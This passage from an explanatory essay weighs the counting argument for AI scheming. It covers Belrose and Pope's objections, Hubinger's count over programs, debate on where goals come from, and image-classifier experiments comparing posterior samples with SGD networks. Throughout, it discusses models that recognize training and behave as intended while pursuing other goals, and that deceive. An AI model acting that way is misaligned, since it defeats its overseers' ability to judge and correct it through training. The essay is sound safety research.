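Scheming is harder to rule out this way. Unlike the program in the coin game, a capable schemer could recognize when it was in training and behave as intended, whatever its goal, so adding new kinds of training examples might not separate the goals.

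### Counting functions or programs

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot generalize. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more get new inputs wrong than right. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. If all of these were equally likely, the chance of getting more than half of the other problems right would be about one in 10^185,000,000. Real networks generalize on this task because random weights favour simple functions and training does not pick evenly among the functions that fit.

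Belrose and Pope conclude that treating goals as equally likely is also unjustified, and they put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objection succeeds against a uniform count, but it does not justify such a low estimate, which needs support from their other arguments. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues.

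Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the count should run over programs or weights, not functions. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Counting functions makes memorizing seem more likely, because only one line fits the points and there are many ways to memorize them. But many programs draw the same line. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, a rule for the line takes 100 bits, and a table of the points takes 600. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2^900 programs draw the line and only 2^400 use the table, including every way of behaving on new points. The line is 2^500 times more likely. This count correctly predicts generalization and, like ordinary random networks, favours functions with short descriptions.

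A later commenter argued that a count could get generalization right and still favour unintended goals. A program might consist of a capable planner followed by a 30-bit description of its goal. If the planner would behave well in training with any 30 bits in that place, only about one such program in a billion would have the intended goal. All of them would do well on ordinary test data, so neural networks' success on such data does not refute this version of the argument.

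The argument depends on strong assumptions. The program has to store its goal separately from everything else, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a design. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and networks usually perform better when training adapts the whole network to a task. Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a way of describing behaviour. If they are right, there may be no separate description of the goal for random bits to fill. Critics answered that people seem to have internal goals and sometimes scheme, so a general objection to internal goals would wrongly rule them out in people too.

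The planner also has to be able to deceive, which is rare among random networks. The commenter replied that the question concerns powerful systems, which can already plan and deceive. Planning ability is then part of the criterion, so its rarity among random networks no longer matters. Deception may still require extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and a measure that favours fast programs would give deceivers less weight. The commenter accepted this but thought the effect might be tiny.

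It is also unclear whether a measure over programs applies to neural networks. One of the essay's authors pointed out that training adjusts the weights of a network with fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger was willing to count over the actual weights, but doubted that researchers understand them well enough to do it.

| Position | Ensemble and measure | What training tests | Assumption about the search |
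|---|---|---|---|
| Strict counting argument | Goals, each with roughly equal weight | Whether the model earns high reward | It finds kinds of goal in proportion to their number |
| Parody by Belrose and Pope | Functions, all equally likely | Whether the function fits the examples | It picks evenly among functions that fit |
| Hubinger's count | Programs or weights, which favours simple algorithms | Whether the algorithm performs well in training | It roughly follows the measure |
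| Belrose and Pope's own view | No count over goals; they start from behaviour in the training data | Whether the model reproduces that behaviour | It favours networks that generalize as people want |

Another commenter's objection applies to the last entry in the table. The biases of training probably have nothing to do with what people want, but when a network generalizes badly, its developers collect different data and try again. The networks in use therefore come from training runs that people have selected. That process works only for failures that people notice.

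### Where the goals come from

Later contributions focus more on the process that produces goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that a "random" goal, like a random chord of a circle, means little until someone specifies how to draw it. In the discussion that followed, the post's author accepted that counting gives some evidence about goals, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train these systems.

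A critic answered that the choice of measure hardly matters, because under almost any distribution over the weights of an enormous network, only a tiny fraction of the highly intelligent systems would have friendly goals, unless someone built very specific information into the distribution. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce legs. Yet it is not hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs.

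The example of legs is a good reply to anyone who argues from the random ensemble alone, since strict selection can make a feature common even if it is very rare in random samples. But legs affect survival, so selection can favour them directly. Training cannot directly favour a friendly goal over an unfriendly one that produces the same behaviour. The example is therefore most relevant to goals that lead to different behaviour somewhere in training, and least relevant to scheming.

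*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues from the biases of the learning process rather than from counting. According to the paper, several goals are consistent with the rewards, and these biases determine which of them generalizes. For example, networks may be biased toward learning robust, high-level concepts, and a goal expressed in such concepts would extend to longer periods than those in training. The paper describes the emergence of undesirable long-term goals from training as the most uncertain of the factors that could lead to deception.

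In language models, researchers can measure part of the relevant ensemble. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Belrose and Pope note that this second stage works like Bayesian inference. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. If the adjustment reaches its optimum, the new probability is

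p(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

This formula is the same as the one for selection, with the original model's responses as the random ensemble. Two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the original model. Researchers can sample the original model's responses, so they don't need to guess what a random set of weights would do. However, the formula covers only the prompts used in training, and a difference in goals might first appear on other prompts.

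### Random and trained networks on corrupted images

Nobody has drawn a random sample of capable AI systems and examined their goals. The closest measurements come from image classifiers. Researchers can take random networks that fit the training data and compare them with networks trained with SGD, using inputs unlike any in training.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights like a particle sliding over a landscape. The method takes far too much computation for ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it took as much as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data, run on 512 specialized chips. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

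| Networks | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of posterior samples, averaged | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% |

Averaging the predictions of many networks cancels some of their individual mistakes, so the fairest comparison is between the two methods' averages. The posterior samples were 1.1 percentage points better on ordinary images but 6.1 points worse on corrupted ones. This reversal complicates Belrose and Pope's argument, which cites evidence that training performance is a good guide to performance even on rather different test data. That evidence may apply only to networks trained in similar ways.

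Single networks differed even more. On handwritten digits with heavy noise, a network trained with SGD was nearly 60 percent accurate, while a single posterior sample was only about 20 percent accurate. All the methods had performed similarly on clean digits.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of the digit images are always black, which the network receives as zero. A weight attached to one of these pixels is always multiplied by zero, so its value does not affect the fit. Its posterior distribution is therefore the same as its prior, and each sample gives it a random value. SGD normally includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks such a weight towards zero.

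Suppose a unit has 100 such weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to all 100 pixels. The noise changes the unit's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 in the posterior sample, but by almost nothing in the SGD network. Zero is the most probable value for each weight under the Gaussian prior, but only about one random draw in 10^110 would have all 100 weights within 0.01 of zero. SGD therefore finds weights that are extremely unusual among networks that fit equally well.

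The same applies to any combination of pixels that stays constant in the training images. To test this, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The SGD network was very robust to this noise, unlike the posterior samples, but the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. They also found that a prior that keeps weights small in the untested directions made the samples much more robust to many kinds of corruption, though it did not remove the problem entirely. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) gives a similar explanation, in which corruption activates non-zero weights that had little effect before.

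Part of the gap comes from fit rather than search, because the posterior samples fitted the training data less closely than the SGD networks did. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior a thousandfold closed the gap on noisy digits, which they attributed to the better fit. But sharpening also narrows the prior, which reduces the spread of an untested weight by a factor of about 32. The better fit, the narrower spread, or both could have closed the gap.

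SGD loses most of this advantage without the penalty, because untested weights then stay at their random starting values, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out.

### From pixels to goals

These experiments show that random networks can predict the behavior of trained ones fairly well on familiar inputs but poorly on unfamiliar ones. Goals matter most in situations that training did not cover, so similar behavior on ordinary test images is weak evidence that random and trained networks would have similar goals.

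The experiments don't show that SGD tends to find the intended goal. SGD's penalty made the networks ignore the corner pixels, which happened to be right because those pixels contain no information about the digit. In the coin game, a program could do well in training while ignoring the coin, but ignoring it was wrong. An untested weight with a random value also only adds errors, whereas a model that competently pursues a different goal needs many weights that work together. The image results provide little evidence about how often training would produce such a model.

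A closer test would use the coin game. Researchers could train many programs with the coin always on the right, sample random networks that play equally well, and count how many of each go for the coin when it is somewhere else. They would probably need a sampler like those used for image classifiers, because random networks rarely play well. The comparison would measure how the search affects a simple goal, but it would not settle the dispute about scheming, which concerns systems that can recognize when they are in training.
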